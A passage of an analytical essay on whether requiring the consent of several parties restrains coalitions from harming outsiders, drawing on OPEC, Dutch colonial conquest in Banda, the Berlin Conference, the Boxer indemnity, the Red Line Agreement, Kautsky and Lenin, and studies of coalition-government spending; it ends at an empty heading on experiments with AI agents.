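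Analysts also disagree about how much the exit contributed to the increase. Rahul Choudhary of Rystad Energy said that leaving had helped the UAE do better than its neighbours. Richard Bronze of Energy Aspects gave more credit to its willingness to take risks, which let it restart exports earlier. Every other Gulf producer in OPEC+ (the wider alliance that OPEC formed with Russia and others in 2016) except Oman was producing below its quota, so the war was limiting most of them more than any agreement was. The UAE's extra oil presumably made prices a little lower than they would otherwise have been, but American crude was still trading at around $101 a barrel in early November.

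The UAE had a veto throughout its membership, but it was of limited use. Whether a deadlock helps buyers depends on what happens to production limits when members can't agree. If the limits expire, everyone can produce freely, and one stubborn member is enough to bring the price down. If the limits stay in force until all the members agree to change them, a country that wants to sell more needs its competitors' consent, and the unanimity rule works against buyers. That country can still cheat or leave, since neither requires a vote. A cartel that could prevent both would be much more dangerous to its customers, even with the same members and the same rule.

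Other countries left OPEC before the UAE did. Roeben notes that Ecuador left in 2020 because it needed more revenue than the production cuts allowed, and that Qatar left in 2019 to concentrate on gas. Atkinson thinks Venezuela may be next. The UAE was a bigger loss than any of these, since without it OPEC's share of world crude production in 2025 would have been 31% instead of 35%.

The members who stayed still set targets together, much as the two remaining firms in the example still earn more by restricting output than by competing. Three months after the exit, Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) described the alliance as surprisingly capable of acting but still in conflict over quotas. The alliance left its December production targets unchanged.

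## Colonial companies and agreements among empires

A buyer who dislikes a cartel's price can use less of the product or look for another seller. People whose land several colonial powers wanted had fewer alternatives and much more to lose. Colonial partners also tended to want more varied things than members of a private cartel. But few of them decided by unanimity, so in each case it matters who could have stopped the agreement.

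### The Dutch East India Company

*An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010) reports that merchants in Amsterdam, Middelburg and Rotterdam sent 66 ships to Asia between 1595 and 1601. Small groups ran these voyages as separate partnerships, and merchants who invested in all the Amsterdam expeditions earned an average of 27% a year. The partnerships competed for the same spices, which presumably benefited growers in Asia and buyers in Europe.

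The States General, the Dutch Republic's highest political body, wanted the merchants' companies to merge. The Republic was at war with Spain, whose king also ruled Portugal, and one strong company could carry the war to Asia. The merchants mainly wanted profit. They merged in 1602 only "after much argument and persuasion", as the company's lawyer, van Dam, wrote almost a century later in his *Description of the Founding of the V.O.C.* (the initials of the company's Dutch name).

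Their consent was not entirely free. The company's charter, translated in Reynders's *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (2009), let investors who disliked the merger withdraw their money with interest. But it also barred everyone else from sailing to Asia for 21 years, apart from a four-year grace period for firms that already had permission. A right to refuse protects people much less when someone else can make the status quo worse. A merchant who refused this merger could not carry on as before, so he had to compare joining with losing his trade.

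The Dutch East India Company had six regional chambers and a central board of 17 directors. Amsterdam supplied 57% of the starting capital but held only eight seats. Zeeland had four, the other chambers had four between them, and the last seat rotated among the chambers outside Amsterdam. World History Encyclopedia's *Dutch East India Company* describes the rotating seat as a counterweight to Amsterdam's strength. Amsterdam therefore needed at least one ally to win a vote, but no chamber had a veto. If the directors could not agree on something important, or were uneasy about overruling one another, the States General decided.

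These rules protected the smaller ports from Amsterdam but did nothing for people in Asia, because forts, troops and a spice monopoly served both the merchants' profits and the government's war. The charter authorized the company to build forts and keep armed forces. In the 1590s, nine Amsterdam merchants had sent out four ships with orders to fight only in self-defence. Van Dam reports that when these ships met a Spanish vessel with a valuable cargo, they let it go. The merger was one change since then, but the new company also had far more money and the authority of a state at war.

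Some investors objected to the fighting. Gelderblom and colleagues describe a conflict between commercially minded shareholders and a war party that controlled the board and had direct access to the States General. Several leading shareholders left the board within a few years. Isaac le Maire, one of the original Amsterdam directors, sent the Republic's highest official a long complaint in 1609 and then tried to drive down the company's share price. The policy didn't change, since shareholders had no power over the board and could not withdraw their capital for ten years.

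If these shareholders had held a veto, the company might have fought less. They were worried about their money rather than about Asians, but a veto used for that reason would have protected people in Asia just as well. The company therefore fits poorly with the objection to the moderation argument, because its worst decisions came from a board that could ignore its critics.

### The conquest of Banda

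Nutmeg and mace grew only on the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia. The islands' merchants sold to whoever paid most and played European buyers off against one another. The company's directors wanted it to be the only buyer. *The VOC genocide* (Isnaeni, 2010) quotes their order to an admiral to take the islands that grew cloves and nutmeg "either through negotiation or violence".

The company first tried treaties. A 1616 treaty, which *Treaties, Trade and Violence* describes as a standard company template, bound the Bandanese to hand over all their nutmeg and not to trade with the company's competitors. The Bandanese kept selling to others, including the English, who offered better prices. They also asked the English for weapons and protection, and an English garrison held out on the small island of Run for about four years.

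In 1619 the Dutch and English governments made peace and gave the English company a third of the spice trade. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the Dutch company's governor-general, was furious at having to share. The Bandanese were not a party to the agreement, and it left them without a rival power willing to fight for them. Coen invaded in 1621 with about 1,900 men. His soldiers destroyed villages, executed chiefs and deported hundreds of people to Batavia, now Jakarta. The Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor* notes that most of the dead had fled into the mountains and died there of hunger and hardship.

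Estimates of the losses differ greatly, partly because they count different things. Coen reported about 2,500 deaths on Lontor, the largest island. The historian Hans Straver estimates that, of Lontor's 4,500 to 5,000 inhabitants, a similar number died and about 1,700 were enslaved. Other historians estimate that only about 1,000 of 15,000 inhabitants remained across all the islands. The missing 14,000 include people who were enslaved by the company or escaped to other islands, although the figure is sometimes quoted as a death toll. *Genocide in the Spice Islands* (2023) judges that Coen's campaign was a genocide and destroyed the Bandanese civilization in the islands. The company then brought in enslaved workers to grow the nutmeg.

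### Berlin, 1884–85

Fourteen governments met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885 to discuss trade and territory in Africa. They included the main European powers, the Ottoman Empire and the United States, but no African government.

The powers at the Berlin Conference disagreed about who should control the mouth of the Congo. Britain had been ready to recognize Portugal's claim, which France and Germany opposed. Britain and France were also rivals on the Niger. But most of the powers could agree that no major rival should get the Congo, and King Leopold II of Belgium offered an alternative. His private association promised free trade, and Belgium was too small to threaten the other powers. By the end of the conference, nearly all of them had recognized the association in separate treaties.

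The conference's General Act provided for free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation on both rivers. It also required a power that claimed new land on the African coast to notify the others and establish real authority there. Most of the borders came from later treaties between pairs of governments, although people often say that the conference divided up Africa. The Berlin rules mainly made colonial powers less likely to fight one another over their claims.

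Each government decided only whether to bind itself, so this was not a unanimity rule. The United States never ratified the Act, but it took effect among the others anyway. A government with moral objections could have stayed out, but it probably could not have stopped the rest.

The signatories also promised to look after the welfare of the African population. Leopold's officials took hostages and burned villages to force the Congolese to collect rubber. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the deaths are uncertain, but they run into the millions. Leopold also broke the promise of free trade by reserving much of the land and its products for his state and favoured companies.

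The other governments were slow to act on either breach. British campaigners and merchants eventually pressed their government to act, and Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908. So an objection from inside the coalition did help the Congolese, but only after more than twenty years, and partly because some of the objectors were losing money.

### China, 1900–01

In 1900 a Chinese movement known as the Boxers attacked foreigners and Chinese Christians, and besieged the foreign legations in Beijing with support from the imperial court. Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States sent troops. They had an urgent reason to cooperate because their diplomats were inside the legations. But after relieving the legations, foreign troops spent months on punitive expeditions through the surrounding provinces, including against people who had not taken part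 in the uprising.

The eight governments had different plans for China. Russia had occupied Manchuria and wanted to stay, which alarmed Japan. Britain and the United States were more interested in keeping Chinese markets open to everyone. The American government also argued for a smaller indemnity than most of its partners wanted.

The eight governments in the expedition had no formal voting rule, and none could veto what the others did in the field. When Russia pulled most of its soldiers out of Beijing, the others stayed. In September 1901 the eight governments and three more signed a settlement with China that set the indemnity at 450 million taels of silver. China was to pay it off by 1940, with interest that would have more than doubled the total.

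The coalition members set the Boxer indemnity largely by adding up their own claims, so each could ask for more without taking anything from its partners. If the total had been fixed in advance, they could have quarrelled over the shares. Russia received the largest share, about 29%, followed by Germany with 20%. Chinese taxpayers, most of whom had nothing to do with the Boxers, paid the indemnity.

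The United States later used part of its share to pay for Chinese students to attend American universities. This concession came several years after the settlement and did not reduce what China owed anyone else.

### The red line

In March 1914 British and German interests agreed to look for oil together in the Ottoman Empire. Qatar Digital Library's *File 3877/1912 Pt 3 'Turkey in Asia'* lists the parties, which included both governments, Deutsche Bank and the companies that became BP and Shell. Under a "self-denying" clause, the partners promised to seek oil in Ottoman territory only through their joint venture, the Turkish Petroleum Company.

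Five months later Britain and Germany were at war. A British official recorded in Qatar Digital Library's *File 2249/1915 Pt 4 'Oil* that the British liquidated the German stake and took it over. In 1920 Britain agreed to let France have it. American companies were still shut out. According to the magazine GEO ExPro, the American government demanded equal access in 1921, and the British gave way after some resistance.

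Anglo-Persian, the future BP, gave up half of its stake to let the Americans in and received a 10% royalty in return, a clear example of a side payment. From July 1928, Anglo-Persian, Shell, a French company and an American group each held 23.75%. The remaining 5% belonged to Calouste Gulbenkian, an Armenian businessman who had helped set up the original deal.

The partners kept the self-denying clause. Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 10 Overview* says that at one of the meetings someone drew a red line on a map around the old Ottoman Empire to mark where the clause applied. According to Country Studies, Gulbenkian had insisted on the clause because he feared that the big companies would set up other ventures without him. His 5% share would have carried little weight in a vote, but the clause meant that none of the big companies could legally go ahead alone inside the line.

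Of the colonial cases, this is the closest to a veto, although it applied only to independent projects. It protected the smallest member well. It also kept the partners out of oil development in much of the Gulf region until after the Second World War, but this restraint did little to help governments there that wanted someone to develop their oil.

Iraq had particular reason to complain. In 1920 Britain and France had agreed that local interests could take up to a fifth of the shares in a private oil company there. The concession that Iraq signed in 1925, while under British control, gave it royalties but no shares. The American government had also been an outsider, but it was powerful enough to make trouble, so the partners gave American companies a stake. This made the coalition larger and more diverse but did not improve its treatment of Iraq.

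The Red Line Agreement bound only the companies that had signed it. Standard Oil of California had not, and in 1933 it outbid the signatories for a concession in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia got better terms because one large oil company had stayed out of the agreement.

### When rivalry protected people

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British territory in Burma and Malaya and French territory in Indochina. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and France took most of what is now Laos. Britain did not want the French to come any closer. In January 1896 the two governments promised each other not to send troops into the Chao Phraya basin, the heart of Siam, without the other's consent.

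Each empire now had a veto over an invasion by the other, and the centre of Siam stayed independent. This is good evidence for the moderation argument, though Siam's own diplomacy and reforms also mattered. The protection did not extend to the edges of the country, and Siam gave up provinces in western Cambodia to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. Siam had no say in the 1896 promise, which the two empires could have set aside whenever they both wished.

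An invented example shows why a mutual veto might protect only part of a country. Suppose an empire would gain 10 from conquering the country and lose 4 in the fighting, while its rival would lose 8 from having a stronger neighbour.

- If either empire can act alone, moving first brings a gain of 6 and moving second a loss of 8, so both have reason to hurry.
- If each needs the other's consent, neither can take the whole country. The conqueror would gain only 6, which is not enough to compensate its rival for a loss of 8.
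- If they divide the country equally, each gets land worth 5 at a cost of 2. Both gain 3, so both agree.

The country survives whole only if each empire would lose more than 3 from a shared border. Britain and France seem to have valued a buffer between them enough to spare the centre of Siam but not its edges.

Ethiopia used European rivalry in a different way. In 1889 its emperor, Menelik II, signed a treaty with Italy. Italy then claimed that the Italian text made Ethiopia a protectorate, though the Amharic text did not. Menelik renounced the treaty and built up a large stock of modern rifles, some from Italy and many from France and Russia, which did not want Italy to dominate the region. In March 1896 his army defeated the Italians at Adwa, and Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence. His soldiers would have had a harder time if the European powers had agreed not to arm them.

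The Ethiopian army also used its rifles to conquer peoples to the south, who had no European patrons. And Ethiopia's protection did not last. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed on their interests in the country without Menelik taking part. By 1935, rivalry in Europe worked against Ethiopia. Britain and France wanted Italian support against Germany, so they did little to stop Italy when it invaded and conquered the country.

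### When rivalry brought war

Britain conquered Sudan partly because it worried that another power would reach the upper Nile first. In July 1898 a small French expedition reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, after a two-year journey across Africa. In September a British-led army killed about 10,000 Sudanese at Omdurman, and its commander then took gunboats up the river to confront the French. Britain and France came close to war before France withdrew, but far more Sudanese died than British or French.

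The end of such a rivalry could be just as bad for outsiders. In 1904 France accepted Britain's position in Egypt, and Britain gave France a largely free hand in Morocco. As in the package of pet projects that Ana, Ben and Cleo could agree on, each side dropped its objection to something the other wanted. Egyptians and Moroccans had no part in the bargain. Morocco became a French protectorate in 1912, with a zone under Spanish control.

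Rivalry among empires both helped and hurt China. In 1895 Russia, France and Germany made Japan return a peninsula it had just taken from China, but three years later Russia leased the peninsula's tip. Russia and Japan then fought over the region in 1904 and 1905, with much of the fighting on Chinese soil.

Rivalry among empires protected people best when the empires could block each other and the people had a government and an army that could use the time or weapons the rivalry gave them. It was most dangerous where an empire could win by arriving first. This is an important limit on the moderation argument, because disagreement among several powers restrains them only if each needs the others' consent or fears their response.

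### Kautsky's cartel of empires

Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of Germany's Social Democrats, thought that the great powers might stop competing for colonies and exploit the rest of the world together. He set out the idea in *Ultra-imperialism* (Kautsky, 1914), which he had mostly written before the First World War and published six weeks after it began.

Kautsky argued that industrial economies grow faster than agricultural ones, so industrial countries keep needing more food, raw materials and customers from elsewhere. Free trade once met this need. Later, countries such as Germany and France wanted their own industries, and the great powers began dividing up the agricultural regions. They took political control partly to protect their railways and mines, and partly to stop the colonies from developing competing industries.

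He then separated two features of imperialism that people usually treat together. The first was the subjection of the colonies, which he thought capitalists would never give up voluntarily. It would end only when the colonized peoples or the workers of the industrial countries were strong enough to end it. The second was the arms race among the empires, which he thought capitalists could do without.

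In fact he thought it was ruining them. Military spending competed with investment for capital, and governments had to pay more to borrow. The price of German 3% government bonds had fallen from 89 in 1905 to 77 in mid-1914, and the French equivalent had fallen from 99 to 83. The empires also faced growing resistance in Asia and North Africa that threatened all of them. He thought war might lead to "a federation of the strongest, who renounce their arms race", just as competition had driven big firms to form cartels.

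Ultra-imperialism raises the objection to the moderation argument on a world scale. The member empires have rival ambitions but a shared interest in cheap raw materials and obedient colonies, so peace among them could harm everyone else. Kautsky wrote that socialists would have to fight ultra-imperialism as hard as imperialism.

Kautsky was more careful in his published essay than New Left Review's *Presentation of Kautsky* suggests when it describes him as confidently predicting that the war was impossible. He warned that the arms race might speed up after the war, which would make the peace only "a short armistice", and admitted that a union of the empires looked unlikely at the time.

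### Lenin's reply

In *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, written in 1916, Lenin accepted that empires could form such alliances and cited their joint suppression of the Boxers. But he argued that the alliances could not last, and called them "truces" between wars.

Lenin's reason was that empires divide territory according to their strength, and their strength changes at different rates. Fifty years earlier, Germany had been weak compared with Britain, and Japan compared with Russia. A division that matched the balance of power when the empires agreed on it would not match it twenty years later, and the countries that had grown stronger would demand more. Fearon's argument about shifting power is similar, although Lenin blamed capitalism and Fearon blamed the lack of anyone to enforce agreements.

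For thirty years events mostly supported Lenin's view. By 1904, two of the eight powers that had marched on Beijing together were at war with each other. In the First World War, Germany and Austria-Hungary fought the other six. The next peace lasted only two decades, which also fits Kautsky's warning about an armistice.

But even a short truce among empires can do lasting harm. The expedition to China took little more than a year, but the powers left behind a payment schedule that ran for nearly four decades. China got some relief when the powers went to war with each other, because it stopped paying the German and Austro-Hungarian shares when it declared war on those countries in 1917. The British and Germans in the oil partnership of 1914 fell out, as Lenin would have expected, but the partnership survived. Within a few years Britain had brought in the French to replace the Germans and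 was making room for the Americans, so the people of Iraq faced a joint venture both before and after the war.

Kautsky's forecast looked better after 1945. Jacobin's *Kautsky Was Wrong. Then He Was Right* (2026) argues that the post-war order resembled what he had described. The leading capitalist countries stopped fighting one another and built shared institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. West Germany and Japan also grew much faster than Britain and the United States for several decades. Lenin expected this kind of uneven growth to cause wars, but these countries did not go to war over it.

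It is hard to know how much of this Kautsky's theory explains, because the same countries also had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, depended on American protection, and lived with the threat of nuclear war. Unpopular Front's *Kautsky's Fable* adds that the Cold War was hardly peaceful, since the two blocs fought through proxies. It identifies the period after the Soviet collapse, when American power was unrivalled and trade agreements multiplied, as another possible case of ultra-imperialism, but that period was also short.

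The other half of the forecast, joint exploitation, is even harder to judge. Most colonies became independent between the 1940s and the 1970s, often because their people had grown strong enough to make colonial rule too difficult to maintain. This is one of the two ways Kautsky thought it could end. Critics say that rich countries kept exploiting poorer ones through loans and trade rules, but some poor countries, such as South Korea, became rich within that system. Lenin seems to have been right that agreements among empires were fragile, but wrong to think that capitalist powers could not keep the peace among themselves for several generations.

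### Missing comparisons

Historians remember the Berlin Conference because of what followed it, but as with cartels, nobody has counted the plans that failed because a potential partner objected. The Ottoman Empire, for example, survived many plans to divide it, partly because the powers could not agree on who should get Constantinople.

Racism is a rival explanation for much of this history. Many of the governments at Berlin regarded Africans as inferior and would probably have ignored their interests under any voting rule. The members of these coalitions had different ambitions but similar attitudes to the people they ruled. A coalition whose members disagreed about how to regard those people might have behaved much better.

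Japan's place in the China expedition suggests that European racism was not the whole explanation. Japan was also a target of that racism. At the Paris peace talks in 1919, it proposed that the League of Nations recognize racial equality. A majority of the drafting commission, 11 of 17, voted in favour, but the proposal failed because the chair, the American president Woodrow Wilson, ruled that it needed unanimous support. This is the clearest example from this period of a unanimity requirement blocking something that might have helped outsiders, although Japan was no champion of colonized peoples and ruled Korea and Taiwan itself.

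The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison with single empires. Spain conquered much of the Americas under one crown, with catastrophic results, and Leopold ran the Congo as his personal state. But Portugal traded at Banda for much of the 16th century without conquering it, probably because it lacked the means. These examples differ in too many ways to show whether several empires acting together were more dangerous than one acting alone. To test that, we would need to compare similar territories, some facing a single empire and others a coalition whose members held real vetoes. Predictions about AI systems based on colonial history have the same problem.

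## Multiparty governments and spending paid for by others

Parliamentary democracies allow something closer to the comparison that colonial history lacks, because elections keep changing how many parties have to agree on a budget. One party may govern alone, or five may govern together. A coalition partner can often bring down the government by leaving, so each has something like a veto. With decades of budgets from dozens of countries, researchers can estimate how spending changes when one more party has to consent. These estimates are the closest thing to a statistical test of the moderation argument, though they measure spending, which may or may not leave anyone worse off.

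### Madison's factions and Tsebelis's veto players

James Madison made the political version of the moderation argument in *Federalist 10*, published in November 1787. He worried about majorities that share an interest in oppressing everyone else, and his remedy was a larger republic. "Extend the sphere, and you take in a greater variety of parties and interests," he wrote. A majority is then less likely to have a common motive for oppression, and if it does, its members will find it harder to act together.

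Madison's factions have no vetoes. He relied on the difficulty of assembling a majority with a bad purpose, which works only if variety among factions makes such purposes rare. He saw that this might fail with taxation, which he thought tempts a ruling party perhaps more than any other kind of law, since its own supporters keep every shilling it shifts onto the minority.

The political scientist George Tsebelis gave a modern version in 1995. In his theory, a *veto player* is anyone who must agree before a policy can change. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the harder it is to change policy. *Public Spending, Public Deficits and Government Coalitions* (Blais, Kim and Foucault, 2010) describes some of the evidence. Tsebelis found that Western European governments passed fewer laws when the partners were ideologically further apart, and he and Eric Chang found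 that the make-up of such governments' budgets changed less from year to year.

Tsebelis's claim is narrower than the moderation argument. He predicts that policy will move less, which helps outsiders only if the existing policy treats them well. He also expects governments with many veto players whose positions are far apart to cope badly with a sudden shock.

### How partners pass on the bill

Suppose a country consists of five equal groups, such as farmers and pensioners, who split all taxes equally. Each group wants a programme that costs 100, is worth 70 to that group and does nothing for the others. No programme is worth its cost, but farmers pay only 20 of the 100 for theirs, so they gain 50 from it.

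Now let some of the groups govern together and fund all their own programmes.

| Groups in government | Tax per group | Each governing group | Each group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | +50 | −20 |
| 3 | 60 | +10 | −60 |
| 4 | 80 | −10 | −80 |
| 5 | 100 | −30 | – |

If three groups govern and each has a veto, the package passes, and the two groups left out lose 60 each. If a fourth group joins and the partners still vote on the package as a whole, they all reject it. This is Wicksell's case for unanimity again, and a point in favour of vetoes.

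Most of the researchers who study coalition budgets nevertheless expect more parties to mean more spending. Bawn and Rosenbluth (2006), in *Short versus Long Coalitions*, explain why with a similar example in which programmes can vary in size. A programme of size x is worth x to its group and costs x², which all five groups share equally. Farmers want theirs to grow until one more unit of benefit costs them a unit of tax, which happens at x = 2.5. The same three groups govern throughout, and only the number of parties representing them changes. (Bawn and Rosenbluth give the programme sizes and total costs, and the gains and losses follow from their formulas.)

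| Parties in government | Programme sizes | Total cost | Governing groups | Each group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.83 each | 2.08 | +0.42 each | −0.42 |
| Two | 1.25, 1.25 and 2.5 | 9.38 | −0.63, −0.63 and +0.63 | −1.88 |
| Three | 2.5 each | 18.75 | −1.25 each | −3.75 |

A party that represents all three groups counts three fifths of every programme's cost, so it keeps the programmes small, while a farmers' party counts only the fifth that farmers pay. If each party controls the ministry it cares about most, total spending is nine times as high with three parties as with one.

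But in the three-party case even the governing groups would be better off with no programmes, so under a real unanimity rule any of them would veto the package. If they bargained over everything at once, they could agree on the single party's budget, and all of them would gain. In the model, though, each partner leaves the others' ministries alone in return for the same freedom.

In *How Do Electoral Rules Shape Party Structures, Government Coalitions, and Economic Policies?*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (2003) similarly assume that each coalition party alone sets the spending on its own group. They suggest that this could happen if rejecting a partner's proposal led to a government crisis. A party will probably not risk its place in government to block a partner's farm subsidy.

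If coalitions do spend more, the reason may be that the partners have divided up the budget rather than that each can block it. These explanations are hard to separate statistically, because governing parties nearly always have both a share of the ministries and the power to leave the coalition.

### Something for everyone

In theory, a bare majority in the American Congress could fund projects in its own districts and make the rest of the country help pay, but spending coalitions were often close to unanimous. Barry Weingast's *A rational choice perspective on congressional norms* (1979) attributes this to what legislators want before they know who will be in the majority.

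Suppose five legislators each have a project that costs 100 and is worth 120, and all five share the costs equally. If three of them fund only their own projects, those three gain 60 each and the other two lose 60 each. A legislator with an equal chance of ending up in any position expects to gain 12 on average. If all five projects are funded, she gains 20 for certain, so all of them prefer a norm of including everyone. If the projects were worth only 70, the same norm would cost each legislator 30, compared with an average loss of 18 under the majority's package, and they would no longer have this reason to prefer it.

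In 1981 Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen added a prediction about project size, now known as the law of 1/n. If n districts share the taxes, each pays 1/n of the cost of its own project, so each wants a bigger project as the number of districts grows. With Bawn and Rosenbluth's formulas, a group in a country of ten would want a programme of size 5 instead of 2.5, at four times the cost. A near-unanimous vote for a spending bill may therefore mean only that every district got something.

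Chari and Cole (1995), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Pork Barrel Spending*, point out that under majority rule a bill's sponsor needs only half the votes, so she has to consider the costs to only half the representatives. Under unanimity she would have to consider the costs to all of them.

### More parties, more spending?

Bawn and Rosenbluth tested their prediction on 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 1998, using 447 yearly observations. The average number of governing parties ranged from 1.0 in Britain, Greece and Spain to 4.3 in Belgium. They left out Switzerland, where the four main parties routinely share the executive.

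Each additional party in government was associated with an increase in public spending of 0.28% to 0.47% of GDP the following year, depending on the statistical method. For the average country in the sample, even the low figure comes to more than a billion dollars a year. Because each year's spending depends heavily on the previous year's, the equations, taken literally, imply that a permanent additional party would eventually raise spending by 2.3% to 3.5% of GDP. Public spending averaged 46% of GDP, so this increase is noticeable but not ruinous. After Bawn and Rosenbluth controlled for the number of parties in government, the number in the legislature made no detectable difference.

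Countries with many governing parties differ from the rest in other ways too. Bawn and Rosenbluth accounted for the permanent differences by comparing each country with itself over time, and the estimated link between the number of governing parties and spending grew stronger. They also controlled for unemployment, income, trade, the age of the population and the government's ideology. But something they did not measure, such as a change in what voters want, could still both split the party system and raise spending.

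*Electoral Rules and Government Spending in Parliamentary Democracies* (2007), the published version of the work by Persson and colleagues, uses electoral systems to study how coalitions affect spending. Proportional representation lets more parties into parliament, which leads to more coalitions. If proportional representation affects spending in no other way, researchers can use differences in electoral rules to isolate the effect of coalitions. The 2003 version used data on about 50 parliamentary democracies in the 1990s and about 40 over the period 1960–98. Single-party majorities governed in 63% of cases under majoritarian rules and 17% under proportional ones. Persson and colleagues concluded that proportional representation raises spending, but only by producing more coalition governments.

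The weak point is the assumption that electoral rules affect spending only through the number of parties in government. Iversen and Soskice (2006) argue in *Electoral Institutions and the Politics of Coalitions* that the rules also affect which groups govern together. Under proportional representation, parties of the middle class more often ally with parties of the poor, and these alliances redistribute more. Proportional countries might therefore spend more because of which parties govern, regardless of how many. Countries also rarely change their electoral rules, and Persson and colleagues had only seven relevant reforms in their data, so they relied mostly on comparisons between countries.

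*Time horizons matter* finds that coalition governments have shorter time horizons than single-party ones, and offers this as another possible reason for their higher spending. Ministers who expect to be out of office in a year have less reason to worry about how the spending will be paid for.

Studying bodies that can block laws but run no ministries, such as some second chambers, helps separate the effect of blocking power from that of controlling ministries. *Parties and institutions* (2014), a study of the growth of government, found that divisions among governing parties mattered, while the effect of institutional veto players remained uncertain. This fits the view that dividing ministries among parties raises spending more than vetoes do, although it doesn't rule out an effect from vetoes.

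Studies of legislature size use better methods and find less support for the theory. *Spatially Targeted Government Spending and Heterogeneous Constituent Cost Shares* (2009) warns that places whose voters want more spending may also want more representatives, so simply comparing places with large and small legislatures can mislead. Where the law gives a town extra councillors once its population passes a threshold, researchers can compare towns just above and just below it. Holzmann and Zaddach used this method on German municipalities in *Legend of the Pork Barrel?* and found a very small effect.

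*The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending* (Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues, 2022) combined 30 articles and found no robust effect in either direction. The studies that followed the same places over time, or used thresholds at which legislature size changes, tended to find that larger legislatures spend less. This is evidence against the law of 1/n as a general law. It tells us less about coalition governments, because an extra councillor has a vote but no veto, and researchers have no comparable threshold that adds a party to a national government. Still, it should lower our confidence in any theory that predicts higher spending simply because more people take part in the decision.

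### Budget rules

Bawn and Rosenbluth suspect that their estimate rose when they compared each country with itself because countries used to large coalitions have learned to restrain them. Some negotiate detailed spending targets before the ministers start work, and others give the finance minister power over the rest of the cabinet.

In *Multiparty Government, Fiscal Institutions, and Public Spending*, Martin and Vanberg (2013) found that formal budget rules greatly weaken, and can even eliminate, the tendency of larger coalitions to spend more. These rules include limits on the size of the budget and requirements that anyone who proposes more spending find an equal cut elsewhere. *Do Large Cabinets Favor Large Governments*, a study of Swiss cantons from 1980 to 1998, found that cantons with larger cabinets had higher spending and revenue, and that balanced-budget requirements reduced the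 effect.

Spending ceilings work by making coalition partners disagree. Without a ceiling, the farmers' party and the pensioners' party can both get what they want while others pay most of the bill. Under a ceiling, an extra euro for farmers has to come out of pensions. This gives the pensioners' party a selfish reason to object, which protects taxpayers in a way that variety among the governing parties alone does not. Cartel members and colonial powers quarrelled in the same way whenever one partner's share had to come from another's.

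Some of the apparent benefit of such rules may come from which countries adopt them, since thrifty voters may want both strict rules and low spending. Coalitions also usually inherit these rules as existing law. Partners who had to agree on a ceiling for themselves might well set it high.

### Who is left out of a budget

The two groups left out of the three-party government are in a much better position than the people of Banda were. They have votes and parties of their own, and after the next election they may be in government while the farmers are out. If the programmes are worth their cost, taking turns in government may leave all five groups better off. If they are not, all five lose on average, though none is a permanent victim.

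Higher spending does not show that anybody lost. Bawn and Rosenbluth say they do not regard most government spending as inefficient, and they end with a warning that countries with many governing parties also tend to have less income inequality. If poor families get decent schools only once a party that represents them joins the government, the rise in spending looks the same in the statistics as a wasteful subsidy, but the extra party has turned outsiders into members. This is close to what Iversen and Soskice describe, and it is one of the better results of a coalition growing.

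Prices might be a more direct measure of harm. A government can help an industry by shielding it from competition, which costs the treasury nothing but can cost customers a good deal. Bawn and Rosenbluth cite research by Ronald Rogowski and Mark Kayser that found higher consumer prices under more proportional electoral systems, and they suggest that coalitions protecting their supporters' industries may be part of the reason. However, customers also vote, and some work in the protected industries.

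Future taxpayers are complete outsiders. In the earlier example, five groups each have a programme that costs 100 and is worth 70. When all five govern together and pay as they go, each loses 30 and the package fails. If they borrow half the money, each pays 50 now for something worth 70, and all five parties approve. Every living citizen has a party with a veto, but the debt of 250 plus interest falls on people who are too young to vote or not yet born. They may also inherit railways and hospitals, so debt is not always a loss to them. But when the money is spent on something that is used up at once, their only protection under a unanimity rule that includes everyone alive is their parents' concern for them.

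The evidence on whether coalitions borrow more is mixed. Nouriel Roubini and Jeffrey Sachs argued in 1989 that multiparty governments are prone to deficits. According to Bawn and Rosenbluth, some later studies agreed, while others found that such governments, if anything, ran smaller deficits.

### Slower in both directions

Blais and colleagues think researchers have asked too simple a question. If every partner can block a change, a coalition should be slow both to raise spending when money is plentiful and to cut it when money is short. They tested this using 544 observations of central government spending, excluding defence and interest, in 32 parliamentary democracies from the early 1970s onwards.

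Each additional governing party was associated with higher spending if the previous year's deficit was above about 1.4% of GDP, and with lower spending otherwise. The estimates imply that an extra party adds about 0.25% of GDP to spending after a deficit of 5% of GDP, and subtracts about 0.3% after a surplus of 3%. When a single party governs, a surplus larger by 1% of GDP is associated with about 0.2% of GDP more spending the next year, but with four parties, spending hardly responds.

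Blais and colleagues point out that governments were running deficits in 70% of Bawn and Rosenbluth's cases, which could explain why extra parties seemed to raise spending. This probably explains only part of the earlier result. In Blais and colleagues' own data, an extra party adds only around 0.1% at the average deficit of about 3% of GDP. That is well below what Bawn and Rosenbluth found, although the two studies measure different parts of public spending.

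This supports Tsebelis fairly well but the moderation argument only partly. Adding a party whose consent the government needs seems to make budgets harder to change. Whether it also reduces what other people pay depends on where the budget stood when the party joined and on what the party wants. Germany's Free Democrats, a small liberal party suspicious of public spending, governed at different times with the centre-left and the centre-right. Blais and colleagues cite a study by Bawn in which the Free Democrats could veto the spending increases that each larger partner favoured. Taxpayers benefited because the extra veto belonged to a party that shared their interest. A farmers' party in the same position might have traded its consent for a subsidy.

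As in the earlier model of members' approval, extra vetoes are least likely to stop measures that suit all the partners, and borrowing suits governing parties with very different programmes. Once a large deficit is in place, it continues without anyone having to propose it again. If the partners cannot agree on whose programme to cut, the debt keeps growing, and each party can now use its veto to protect its own share of the spending from the others.

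## Experiments with AI agents that set prices or form teams

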